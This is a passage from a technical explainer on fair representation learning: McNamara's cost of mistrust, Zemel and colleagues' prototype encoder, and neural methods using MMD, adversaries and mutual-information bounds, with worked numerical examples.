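*Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) recommends this arrangement when the user might want to discriminate or cares only about accuracy. It also suits data released to the public, since nobody can foresee every use. If a single user must report its decisions to a regulator that can punish unfair ones, correcting the classifier directly may be better.

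### The cost of mistrust

Hiding information from every user also restricts those who would have used it fairly. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting loss the cost of mistrust. They judge a decision rule by its combined risk,

combined risk = (error in predicting the label) − λ × (error in guessing the group),

where the last term is the error of someone who tries to guess people's groups from the decisions, and λ sets how much fairness counts. The cost of mistrust is the lowest combined risk a user can reach with the representation, minus the lowest that a trusted party could reach with the original data. It is never negative, because anyone with the original data could encode them and apply the same classifier.

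McNamara illustrates the cost with two equally common types of people and an encoder that makes them indistinguishable. Here the groups are blue and green, and λ is 1.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are blue | 60% | 40% |
| Share qualified, case A | 70% | 90% |
| Share qualified, case B | 30% | 50% |

In case A, the best rule with or without the encoder is to select everyone, so the cost is zero. In case B, a trusted party would select only type 2, while a user of the encoded data would reject everyone, so the cost is 0.05.

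Case B also reveals a weakness in the measure. Half of the type 2 people are qualified, so selecting them causes as many mistakes as rejecting them, and the two rules are equally accurate. The trusted party selects 40% of blue people and 60% of green people, while the user of the encoded data satisfies parity exactly. The measure still counts against the encoder because the combined risk keeps improving as places move from blue to green, even after the selection rates are equal.

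In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) avoid this problem by comparing the best classifier on the fair representation with the best parity rule on the original data. They prove that the difference can be zero when the prediction task is known. To achieve this, the producer must know the full data distribution, have access to the group attribute, and be allowed to use lotteries.

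Before anyone trains a classifier, the producer can limit the cost of mistrust by keeping the encoded records close to the originals. McNamara and colleagues prove that this cost is at most the average distance the encoder moves a record, multiplied by a constant. The constant depends on how quickly the probability of a positive label and the probability of group membership change between similar people. A producer without labels has to assume how quickly the first probability changes.

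When encoders were trained without labels on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, giving more weight to hiding group membership reduced the estimated largest parity gap that any user could create, but moved records further from the originals. Label prediction error rose only slightly, with the smaller rise on Adult.

### When several users share one release

For a single task, a producer can find the best parity rule and release only its yes-or-no decisions. A user loses nothing compared with that rule, but has no other data to use for other tasks. Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, use an example with four people to show why adding a second user can cause a loss. Suppose a school wants to know who will finish a course and a bank wants to know who will repay a loan.

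| Person | Would finish | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Blue 2 | No | No |
| Green 1 | Yes | No |
| Green 2 | No | Yes |

With the original data, the school and the bank could both predict perfectly and satisfy parity, since one person in each group would finish and one would repay. To hide group membership, the producer must give each blue person the same representation as a green one. If Blue 1 is paired with Green 1 and Blue 2 with Green 2, the school can predict all four people correctly, but the bank gets only two right. With the other pairing, the bank can get all four right, but the school gets only two. Either way, the two users together make at most 6 correct predictions out of 8.

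Maio and Chaintreau also study a model in which each user's labels are random and unrelated to other users' labels. The expected loss from parity grows in proportion to the number of users, but the expected extra loss from hiding group membership grows exponentially. Real tasks are often related, which should make the extra loss smaller.

Alternatively, they propose releasing some group information, arranged so that each user's most profitable choice satisfies parity. The producer would have to know what each user wants, and a new user with different aims could still choose unfairly.

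### The 2013 method

Earlier methods corrected one classifier at a time. In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders relabelled the most promising negative records in the disadvantaged group as positive until both groups had equal shares of positive labels. Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard classifier, with a penalty for dependence on group.

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) imposed parity on the data instead. An impartial party would build the representation, and vendors would train whatever classifiers they liked on it. *FARE* (2022) credits Zemel and colleagues with this separation of responsibility, although Dwork and colleagues had already described a fair mapping that a regulator could oversee. Their mapping required someone to supply a measure of similarity between people and covered only the people already in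 the data. Zemel and colleagues learned part of the similarity measure from the data and made the mapping work for new people.

Their encoder uses prototypes, which are invented people with the same kinds of features as real ones. It divides each person among K prototypes and gives larger shares to closer ones. If vₖ is prototype k and d is a distance, the share that person x gives to prototype k is

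P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)).

The shares add up to 1. Each prototype also has a prediction wₖ between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the average of these predictions, weighted by the person's shares.

Suppose applicants have a single feature, a test result x, and there are prototypes at 0 and 2 with predictions 0.2 and 0.8. The distance between an applicant and a prototype is the squared difference in x. An applicant at 0 is at distance 0 from one prototype and 4 from the other, so the applicant's share for the prototype at 0 is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982.

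| Applicant | x | Share for prototype at 0 | Share for prototype at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.2108 |
| Green | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.7892 |
| Green average | 0.5 | 0.741 | 0.259 | 0.3554 |
| Blue average | 1.5 | 0.259 | 0.741 | 0.6446 |

The average scores differ by (0.741 − 0.259) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.289.

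### Three losses

Training moves the prototypes and changes their predictions to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- The parity loss takes the difference between the groups' average shares for each prototype and adds up the absolute values. In the example it is 0.482 + 0.482 = 0.964.
- The reconstruction loss measures how well the shares preserve the original record. The encoder rebuilds each person as the weighted average of the prototypes, and the loss adds up the squared errors. It rebuilds the applicant at 0 as 0.982 × 0 + 0.018 × 2 = 0.036, which is nearly right.
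- The prediction loss adds −log(score) for each qualified person and −log(1 − score) for each unqualified one, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The weights on these losses determine where the prototypes end up. Suppose both blue applicants are qualified and neither green applicant is. The prototype predictions are fixed at 0.2 and 0.8, the reconstruction loss has weight 0.01, and the prediction loss has weight 1. The last three columns give the total loss for three different weights on parity.

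| Prototypes | Parity loss | Reconstruction loss | Prediction loss | Total, weight 0.1 | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.964 | 0.003 | 1.860 | **1.956** | 2.824 | 11.500 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.762 | 0.767 | 2.020 | 2.104 | **2.789** | 9.643 |
| Both at 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.773 | 2.793 | 2.793 | **2.793** |

With a weight of 0.1, the best of these three encoders keeps the prototypes apart and preserves the difference between the groups. With a weight of 10, the best one puts both prototypes in the same place, so everyone has equal shares. This achieves parity by discarding all the information. There is little else to preserve in this example because its only feature is closely tied to group. With more features, the encoder could keep those that are useful and unrelated to group.

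Zemel and colleagues define the reconstruction and prediction losses as sums over people, while their parity loss compares averages. A given weight on the parity loss therefore has less influence in a larger dataset, unless the producer divides the sums by the number of people.

### Different feature weights for each group

The encoder also learns how much each feature counts in the distance:

d(x, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − vₖᵢ)².

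Each group has its own weights αᵢ, because a feature can mean different things in different groups. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where high grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sport does.

Suppose both features run from 0 to 2, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 2). A student has 2 in economics and 0 in sport. If the student's group gives economics a weight of 1 and sport a weight of 0, the student's share for the prototype at (2, 2) is 0.982. If the weights are reversed, the share is 0.018. The same record can therefore lead to opposite predictions, depending on the student's group.

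This flexibility requires the producer to know every new person's group, even though the user never sees it. Where the law restricts decisions based explicitly on a group attribute, having the producer rather than the user apply that attribute may not remove the legal risk. Within a group, however, people with similar records always get similar shares.

On the Adult dataset, the feature whose weight differed most between men and women was never having married, which had a larger weight for women.

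### Choosing the settings

Zemel and colleagues trained the prototypes, predictions and feature weights together with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method. They fixed the weight on the reconstruction loss at 0.01 and tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 on each of the other two losses, as well as 0 on the parity loss. They compared the 30 combinations on held-out validation data.

They chose among the combinations in two ways. One minimized discrimination, which they defined as the difference between the groups' average scores, and the other maximized accuracy minus discrimination. Minimizing discrimination alone is risky, because an encoder that gives everyone the same shares would achieve the minimum.

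The fairness toolkit AIF360 still includes the method. Its current defaults are 5 prototypes and weights of 0.01 on reconstruction, 1 on prediction and 50 on parity. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes this implementation as suited to yes-or-no classification of tabular data.

### Why equal average shares give equal average scores

Zemel and colleagues show that a parity loss of zero makes the groups' average scores equal. Let Mₙₖ be person n's share for prototype k. The person's score is Σₖ Mₙₖwₖ, so the average score in a group of size N is

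(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ Mₙₖwₖ = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σₙ Mₙₖ = Σₖ wₖ × (the group's average share for prototype k).

If both groups have the same average share for each prototype, the right-hand side is the same for both. This holds for any values of wₖ, so a user who trains new prototype predictions for another task also gets equal average scores across the groups.

The difference in average scores is at most half the parity loss. The differences in average shares add up to zero, so the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference. The difference in scores is largest when the prototypes with positive differences have a prediction of 1 and the others have a prediction of 0. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 2, predictions of 0 and 1 would raise the difference in average scores from 0.289 to 0.482, half the parity loss of 0.964.

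### What equal averages leave open

As in the earlier table of scores, equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose every green applicant has a share of 0.5 for the first prototype, while half the blue applicants have a share of 0 and the other half have a share of 1. The average share is 0.5 in both groups, so the parity loss is zero. With prototype predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, the scores are as follows.

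| Group | Scores | Average | Selected at cut-off 0.4 | Selected at cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | All 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Blue | Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The parity gap is 0.50 at both cut-offs, in opposite directions. A probe can also identify everyone's group by checking whether the share is 0.5. The total variation distance between the groups is 1, the largest possible, even though the parity loss is zero.

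The encoder with prototypes at 0 and 2 comes very close to this if all green applicants have a test result of 1 and blue applicants are split evenly between 0 and 2. The blue shares are then 0.982 and 0.018 instead of 1 and 0. Agarwal and Deshpande accordingly call the method a heuristic with no provable guarantee of fairness or accuracy.

The producer could close this gap by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the person's shares as probabilities, and releasing only that prototype instead of the shares. In the example, half of each group would receive each prototype, which satisfies marginal invariance, so no classifier could select the groups at different rates. However, two applicants with identical records could receive different prototypes and different decisions, and so could one person who applied twice.

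Zemel and colleagues argue that the representation contains almost no information about group membership. Their argument applies to a prototype drawn in this way, but when they tested reusing the representation, they gave the new classifier the shares, not a drawn prototype.

### Results on three datasets

Zemel and colleagues compared their method with relabelling, the logistic regression with a penalty, and ordinary logistic regression.

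| Dataset | People | Features | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | By age |
| Adult | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Over 65, or not |

On all three datasets, the prototype method reduced discrimination to very low levels while keeping accuracy fairly high. Relabelling did well on Adult but considerably worse on the much larger Health dataset. The penalty method was more consistent than relabelling, but did not perform as well as the prototype method overall. The prototype method's predictions for people with similar records were also the closest to each other, though a classifier that gave everyone the same score would do perfectly on that test.

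The formulas for accuracy and discrimination use scores rather than the decisions made by applying a cut-off. A qualified person with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct prediction. In the example with green scores of 0.5 and blue scores of 0.2 and 0.8, measured discrimination would be zero because both groups average 0.5. The results are therefore good evidence of similar average scores but weaker evidence of similar selection rates.

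To test whether the representation still revealed group membership, Zemel and colleagues trained a linear predictor of group on the shares. Its accuracy was much closer to chance (50%) than that of a predictor trained on the original features. On the Adult test data, the groups' average shares differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. With ten prototypes, for example, this would limit the difference between the groups' average scores to 0.0135.

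Both tests measure averages. If the average shares are equal, a linear predictor gives both groups the same average score, by the same algebra as above. With groups of equal size, its accuracy on Zemel and colleagues' measure is exactly 50%, even if a non-linear probe could identify everyone's group. McNamara and colleagues warn that a user who cares only about accuracy may prefer a weak test because it makes the representation look fair.

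Later comparisons were less favourable. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) found the method's representations no fairer than the original data with the group attribute removed. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) tested eight methods, including this one, for leaks of group information.

### Reusing the representation for another task

Zemel and colleagues also tested the representation on a transfer task. They removed age from the Adult data, trained the encoder to predict income while hiding sex, and then trained a linear predictor of age on the shares. Compared with predicting age directly from the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%.

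The small loss of accuracy is more informative than the large fall in discrimination, since nothing in the training required the shares to preserve information about age. The fall in discrimination was to be expected, because once the average shares are nearly equal, any linear predictor trained on them must have nearly equal average scores. A non-linear classifier could have produced a larger difference, but the experiment did not include one.

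Testing a representation on one transfer task also gives little evidence that it will serve many users. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many later studies for evaluating mainly on the task used in training. This practice favours encoders that keep only the information needed for that task.

### When group and outcome are related

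Zemel and colleagues had doubts about requiring parity in every case. They noted that existing definitions of fairness aimed to remove all differences between groups, even though the outcome may be related to group membership. Their example is university admissions, where members of one population might be much more likely to succeed than others.

They said their method could accommodate a quota, which fixes each group's share of positive decisions without making the shares equal. But someone would still have to choose the quota, and they hoped for a more general approach that required neither equal shares nor quotas.

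They also wanted representations that were richer than a list of shares and might preserve more information for new tasks. To this end, neural successors such as *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) replaced the prototypes with a trained network.

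## Training a neural encoder to hide group membership

The 2013 prototype encoder represents each person only by their closeness to a few invented people, and its parity loss compares only the groups' averages. A neural network can learn a richer representation, but hiding group membership in it requires a penalty that measures more than a difference in averages. Researchers have built such penalties in three ways: comparing the groups' distributions, training a second network to predict people's groups, and limiting the information in the representation.

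### The common objective

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wrote the training loss in a form that most later methods share:

total loss = task loss + r × reconstruction loss + λ × group penalty.

The task loss is the error of a small network that predicts the label from the representation Z. The reconstruction loss is the error of a decoder, a network that rebuilds the original record from Z. The group penalty measures how strongly Z depends on the group attribute A. Each training step takes a random batch of records, calculates the loss, and moves every parameter of the networks slightly in the direction that reduces it. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, gives that direction. Training repeats this step thousands of times.

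A producer without labels can leave out the task loss, since it is the only loss that uses them. A producer who serves a single task can instead leave out the reconstruction loss. The reconstruction loss matters for transfer tasks, because without it training removes information that does not help with the original task. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, David Madras and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss in their transfer experiments and found that dropping the task loss worked better.

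Many decoders also receive the group attribute. In the earlier example of a blood marker whose normal value differs by sex, an encoder can output only the rise caused by illness. A decoder given the patient's sex can then add the normal value back and rebuild the marker exactly. A decoder without that input would reconstruct the marker better if Z revealed the patient's sex, so the reconstruction loss would work against the group penalty.

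A useless encoder that gives everyone the same Z can satisfy the group penalty on its own. This failure, called collapse, is easy to miss. In the Adult data, only 24.6% of people have high incomes, so a classifier that receives this constant Z and rejects everyone is still 75.4% accurate, with a parity gap of zero.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) considers how much information about the label a representation can keep if it is independent of group. If group and label always coincide, it can keep none, so a constant representation is as good as any other. It can keep all of the information if group and label are unrelated and the features determine the label. Between these extremes, the amount depends on how much the label's base rate differs between groups.

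### Comparing the groups' distributions

The simplest penalty compares the groups' average representations. In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) required these averages to be equal for a linear encoder, in which every entry of Z is a weighted sum of the features. They call this a "crude approximation" of parity, but it makes the constraint easy to handle. They trained on several tasks at once and proved that, with enough tasks, the differences in averages stay nearly as small on new tasks of the same kind.

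As with prototypes, two groups can have equal averages and still differ greatly. Suppose Z is 0 for every green applicant, −1 for half the blue applicants and 1 for the other half. The average of Z is 0 in both groups, but the average of Z² is 0 for green applicants and 1 for blue applicants.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this idea to a very large set of features of Z, such as its powers. If ψ(Z) is the list of features, the penalty is

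‖average of ψ(Z) for blue − average of ψ(Z) for green‖².

Multiplying out the square leaves only products of the form ψ(z)·ψ(z′). A function k(z, z′), called a kernel, can give these products directly, so nobody has to write out the list, which may be infinite. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, here exp(−(z − z′)²), which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. The penalty becomes

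MMD = (average k within blue) + (average k within green) − 2 × (average k between blue and green).

In the example, the average within green is 1. Within blue, half of all pairs are identical and half are 2 apart, for an average of (1 + e⁻⁴)/2 = 0.509. Every blue–green pair is 1 apart, so the average between groups is e⁻¹ = 0.368. The MMD is 1 + 0.509 − 0.736 = 0.773. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

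Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, added this penalty to a variational autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. The encoder receives a person's record and group, and returns a mean and a spread for each entry of Z.
2. The program draws Z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. The decoder receives Z and the group, and rebuilds the record.

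The basic loss for person x in group a is

−log p(x | z, a) + KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is the reconstruction loss. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for that person, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Since the target N(0, I) is the same for every group, this term already encourages Z to be independent of group.

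Training an encoder to hide group membership does not guarantee that its representation, Z, is independent of group. If Z must also predict a label that is related to group, it can still end up containing information about group. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty directly discourages this. Louizos and colleagues also trained the encoder with the labels, because removing group information without them can remove much of the information Z holds about a related label. For more than two groups, they compared each group's distribution of Z with the overall distribution.

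Computing the MMD for a batch of M people takes about M² comparisons. Louizos and colleagues instead compared the group averages of 500 randomly chosen cosine features, which gives nearly the same result much faster.

This method needs each person's group during training and whenever the producer encodes a new record. It doesn't require training an adversary, but a small measured MMD does not ensure a small parity gap. On the Heritage Health data, Madras and colleagues compared two representations with almost the same MMD, 0.000027 and 0.000034. A network trained to predict which patients were over 70 was 76.1% accurate on the first and 78.7% on the second, while always guessing the larger group would have been about 74% accurate.

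### Sufficient representations

Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, replaced both the MMD and the task loss with a single measure of dependence, distance covariance. For two groups, it is proportional to

2 × (average distance between a blue and a green person) − (average distance within blue) − (average distance within green).

In the example above, this is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. If V stands for distance covariance, their loss is

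−α × V(Z, Y) + (1 − α) × V(Z, A) + a small term that keeps Z close to a standard normal distribution.

The first term rewards sufficient representations, which keep everything in the record that helps predict the label. The second penalizes dependence on group membership, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The method needs no decoder or adversary, and needs group labels only during training.

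Zhou and colleagues tested it on about 393,000 online biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. The gap below is the typical difference, in percentage points, between women's and men's true-positive rates across 28 professions.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.10% | 16.30 |
| Distance covariance, α = 0.5 | 80.38% | 12.74 |
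| Repeatedly projecting out gender | 74.33% | 7.86 |
| Several adversaries | 60.15% | 6.10 |

The new method lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap. The other two corrections removed more than half of the gap but lost much more accuracy. The experiment measured something closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity, although the penalty targets parity.

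### Age and other continuous attributes

Most of these penalties assume a few distinct groups. A producer who wants to hide age could divide people into age bands, but this can conceal differences within a band. For example, if each decade has the same number of people, a rule might select 30% of those in their twenties, 50% in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 50% in their fifties. If the producer splits them into two bands at age 40, both bands have a selection rate of 40% and the parity gap is zero.

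*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) uses smoothing instead of age bands. For each person in the data, the method weights every other person more heavily the closer they are in age. It then calculates the MMD between this weighted sample and the whole sample, and averages the square root of the result over everyone. If this average is small, any sufficiently smooth score computed from Z has nearly the same mean at most ages. A yes-or-no decision with a sharp cut-off is not smooth, so the guarantee does not cover selection rates directly.

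In simulations with 100 people, the smoothed estimate was considerably more accurate than estimates from two, three or four bands. On real data, adding bands stopped helping after ten for age in the Adult data and after three for the share of Black residents in a dataset on crime in US communities. The smoothed method gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness in both cases. Kong and colleagues knew of no earlier method that handled continuous attributes without bands, but *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) had already extended adversarial training to such attributes.

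### Training against an adversary

An adversary is a network that predicts each person's group from Z. Edwards and Storkey used its success as the group penalty:

penalty = average of log(probability that the adversary gives to the person's actual group).

The penalty is 0 if the adversary is always certain and correct, and about −0.69 if it gives both groups a probability of 50%. Training alternates between two steps:

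1. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the adversary to increase the penalty.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the encoder, decoder and label predictor to reduce the total loss, which includes λ times the penalty.

Edwards and Storkey compared this method with the prototype encoder on the Adult data and on US hospital records, trying 100 random settings of each. In most comparisons the adversarial method gave a significantly better balance of accuracy and parity. Edwards and Storkey's encoder needs group labels only during training. In their experiments with a method called LAFTR, Madras and colleagues gave the encoder the group attribute as an input, so that encoder needs the attribute for new people too.

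#### What the best adversary guarantees

Madras and colleagues proved that a strong enough adversary limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses only Z. Define an adversary's advantage as

(share of blue people it identifies correctly) + (share of green people it identifies correctly) − 1.

Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and identifying everyone gives 1.

Now take any classifier that uses only Z, and suppose it selects 40% of blue applicants and 30% of green ones. An adversary can copy its decisions, guessing "blue" for everyone selected and "green" for everyone rejected. It is right about 40% of blue applicants and 70% of green ones, so its advantage is 0.40 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.10, the same as the classifier's parity gap. In general, if the classifier selects a share s of blue people and a smaller share t of green people, copying it gives

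s + (1 − t) − 1 = s − t.

An adversary can guess group membership by copying a classifier's decisions, or by reversing them if the classifier favours green people. The best possible adversary does at least as well as this one, so no classifier's parity gap can exceed the best adversary's advantage. That advantage is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z.

The proof requires the best possible adversary. A trained adversary's advantage may be far below the maximum, in which case it doesn't limit how much a classifier's selection rates can differ between groups. In the earlier representation, the two yes-or-no entries always match for blue applicants and never match for green ones. A logistic regression adversary trained on these two entries gives everyone a 50% chance of being blue, so the encoder appears to have succeeded. But a classifier that selects people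 whose entries match still selects every blue applicant and no green ones. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) also warns about weak adversaries and suggests training against several of increasing strength. Certified encoders, the subject of the next section, bound the best adversary's advantage instead of relying on a trained adversary.

#### Counting both groups equally

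LAFTR also changed how training scores the adversary. Madras and colleagues explain why using a representation with a single yes-or-no entry, shown here for 1,000 people.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| Z = 1 | 30 | 20 |

The log penalty is an average over everyone, so it gives little weight to the 50 blue people. The adversary that maximizes it assigns a 3% chance of being blue when Z is 0 and a 40% chance when Z is 1. Both are below one half, so its best guess is "green" for everyone and its advantage is 0. But a classifier that selects everyone with Z = 1 selects 40% of blue people and 3.2% of green people, a gap of 0.368.

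LAFTR first averages the adversary's error within each group, so both groups count equally and the penalty matches the advantage in the proof. The example somewhat overstates the log penalty's fault. The adversary's probabilities still differ between the two values of Z, so the log penalty pushes the encoder to change, though only weakly. On the Adult data, LAFTR's penalty gave higher accuracy than the log penalty when the parity gap was small. Madras and colleagues observe that LAFTR's penalty can be harder to optimize.

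#### Why the adversary should see the representation

Some methods give the adversary only the classifier's output. This protects that classifier's decisions, but a new user may find group information elsewhere in Z. Madras and colleagues compared adversaries that received Z with adversaries that received only the output, using ten transfer tasks from Heritage Health, each predicting insurance claims for a particular condition. They trained the adversaries for equalized odds between older and younger patients and measured the sum of the differences in the two groups' false-positive and false-negative rates.

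The adversary given Z reduced this sum by about 20% on average, compared with classifiers trained on the original records, and had the lowest sum of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. On one task the sum fell from 0.419 to 0.199. The version given only the classifier's output did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty applied to the original task. On average, that penalty gave no protection on new tasks.

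#### How adversarial training fails

Adversarial training may never converge because the encoder and the adversary have opposing losses. Let d be the difference between the groups' average values of Z, and let w be the weight that a simple adversary puts on Z. Moving w in the direction of d reduces the adversary's loss, while moving d against w reduces the encoder's. In a simple example, each round first adds 0.5 × d to w and then subtracts 0.5 × w from d.

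| Round | Adversary's weight w | Group difference d |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.93 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.97 |
| 6 | 0.11 | −1.02 |

After three rounds the difference has nearly disappeared, but after six it is as large as at the start, in the opposite direction. In this example more training does not help, and the result depends on when the producer stops training.

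Training can also fail when the adversary is too strong or learns too slowly. With the log penalty, the training signal that reaches the encoder through the adversary's output is proportional to the probability that the adversary assigns to the wrong group. That probability is 0.5 when the adversary rates both groups equally likely, but only 0.001 when it assigns 99.9% to the correct group, so an encoder trained against a very good adversary hardly learns. If the adversary learns too slowly, the encoder changes faster than the adversary can adapt, and the adversary's predictions are wrong only because they are out of date. A new adversary trained on the finished representation might identify most people's groups.

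Edwards and Storkey sometimes stopped updating the adversary when its accuracy rose above a limit such as 90%, and stopped updating the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a limit such as 60%. This improved some results but not others, and they offer no proof that training converges. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) replaces the adversary with a network that estimates how much Z reveals about group. The paper reports that this network can train fully at every step without weakening the signal to the encoder. However, its estimate is a lower bound, so a poor network still understates how much Z reveals.

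### Limiting the information about group

Mutual information, I(Z; A), measures how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about a person's group. It is zero exactly when Z is independent of group. With two groups of equal size, it can be at most about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Limiting mutual information also limits the parity gap. Let D be the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, and let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population.

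1. I(Z; A) is the weighted average of the KL divergences from each group's distribution to the overall distribution.
2. The overall distribution is a mixture of the two, so its total variation distance is p₁D from group 0 and p₀D from group 1.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance.

Together these give

I(Z; A) ≥ 2p₀(p₁D)² + 2p₁(p₀D)² = 2p₀p₁D².

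No classifier's parity gap exceeds D, so

parity gap ≤ √( I(Z; A) / (2p₀p₁) ).

When the two groups are the same size, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 requires mutual information of at most 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the maximum. Removing 90% of the group information would therefore guarantee very little. The limit is stricter when one group is a small minority. In the example with 950 green people and 50 blue ones, the mutual information is only 0.032 nats, yet the formula allows a gap of up to 0.58, and the actual gap is 0.368.

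Nobody can calculate I(Z; A) exactly for a typical neural encoder, so researchers minimize an upper bound. If the encoder receives only the record X, then

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A).

The first term on the right is all the information Z contains about the record. The second is the information Z adds about the record when the person's group is already known. The difference is the information Z contains about the group.

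Daniel Moyer and colleagues, in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), bounded both terms with a variational autoencoder. The KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed one is, on average, at least the first term. A decoder that receives Z and the group gives a lower bound on the second, which rises as the decoder rebuilds records more accurately. The penalty is then

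average KL divergence + average reconstruction loss,

plus a constant that depends only on the data. These are the two terms in the basic loss of Louizos and colleagues, except that this encoder does not receive the group. The combination works because the KL term makes every piece of information in Z costly, and the decoder already knows the group. Repeating the group in Z adds to the cost without improving the reconstruction.

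This method needs group labels only in training. Its errors are also safer than an adversary's, because a poor decoder makes the bound too high, while a poor adversary makes the leak look too small. But because the constant is unknown, the producer can't calculate a guaranteed maximum gap from the training loss. Too much weight on the KL term can also cause collapse.

In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), Umang Gupta and colleagues replaced the decoder with a matching test. For each person in a batch, a network scores how well their record fits their own Z, compared with the Zs of everyone in the same group. The better the match, the more Z reveals about the person beyond their group. The penalty is the KL term minus this matching score, multiplied by a weight.

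The method's label predictor receives the group along with Z, so Z does not need to carry group information for the training task. The matching score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of people compared, which is 4.2 nats for 64 people from the same group in a batch. If Z contains more detail than that about each person, the penalty overstates the leak and may remove useful information.

### Targeting equalized odds

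All the penalties so far can aim at marginal invariance. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, aimed at class-conditional invariance instead. They trained two adversaries, one on people with positive labels and one on people with negative labels. The encoder and label predictor minimize

label error − λ × (first adversary's error + second adversary's error),

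while each adversary minimizes its own error. All three errors are balanced, meaning that each is the sum of the error rates in the two categories being predicted, so a small category counts as much as a large one. In practice, training uses a weighted log loss as a substitute. The method needs labels and group attributes in training but neither for new people.

If Z has the same distribution in both groups among qualified people, any classifier selects the same share of qualified people from each group. The same holds for unqualified people, so every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds. It will usually not satisfy parity. With a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F in both groups, a group with base rate b has a selection rate of bT + (1 − b)F, which gives

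parity gap = |b₀ − b₁| × |T − F|.

In the running example, the classifier that selects 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants has a parity gap of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, which is the difference in base rates times the difference in selection rates. Zhao and colleagues proved that the gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. But when base rates differ, the gap is zero only if the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

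Equalized odds does not make the groups' overall error rates equal either. The error rates differ by the base-rate difference multiplied by the difference between the false-positive and false-negative rates. Here the error rates are 15% for blue and 12% for green, a difference of 0.30 × |0.10 − 0.20| = 0.03. This is why Zhao and colleagues also balance the label error, which discourages a classifier from making many more mistakes of one kind than of the other.

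On the Adult data, the new method reduced the difference in error rates between men and women almost to zero at λ = 1,000, while the other methods left it near 0.12. Total error rose considerably, because few people in the data have high incomes and balancing gives their labels extra weight. Edwards and Storkey's adversary, which targets parity, reduced the parity gap most. On COMPAS, where positive and negative labels are almost equally common, the new method lost less accuracy than the alternatives.

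### Choosing the penalty weight

The same value of λ can be strong for one penalty and weak for another, so a producer has to try several values and measure the results. Suppose the producer trains one encoder for each value, then trains an ordinary classifier on each representation and gets these results on validation data.

| λ | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 0.13 |
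| 1 | 84.0% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 82.0% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 0.03 |
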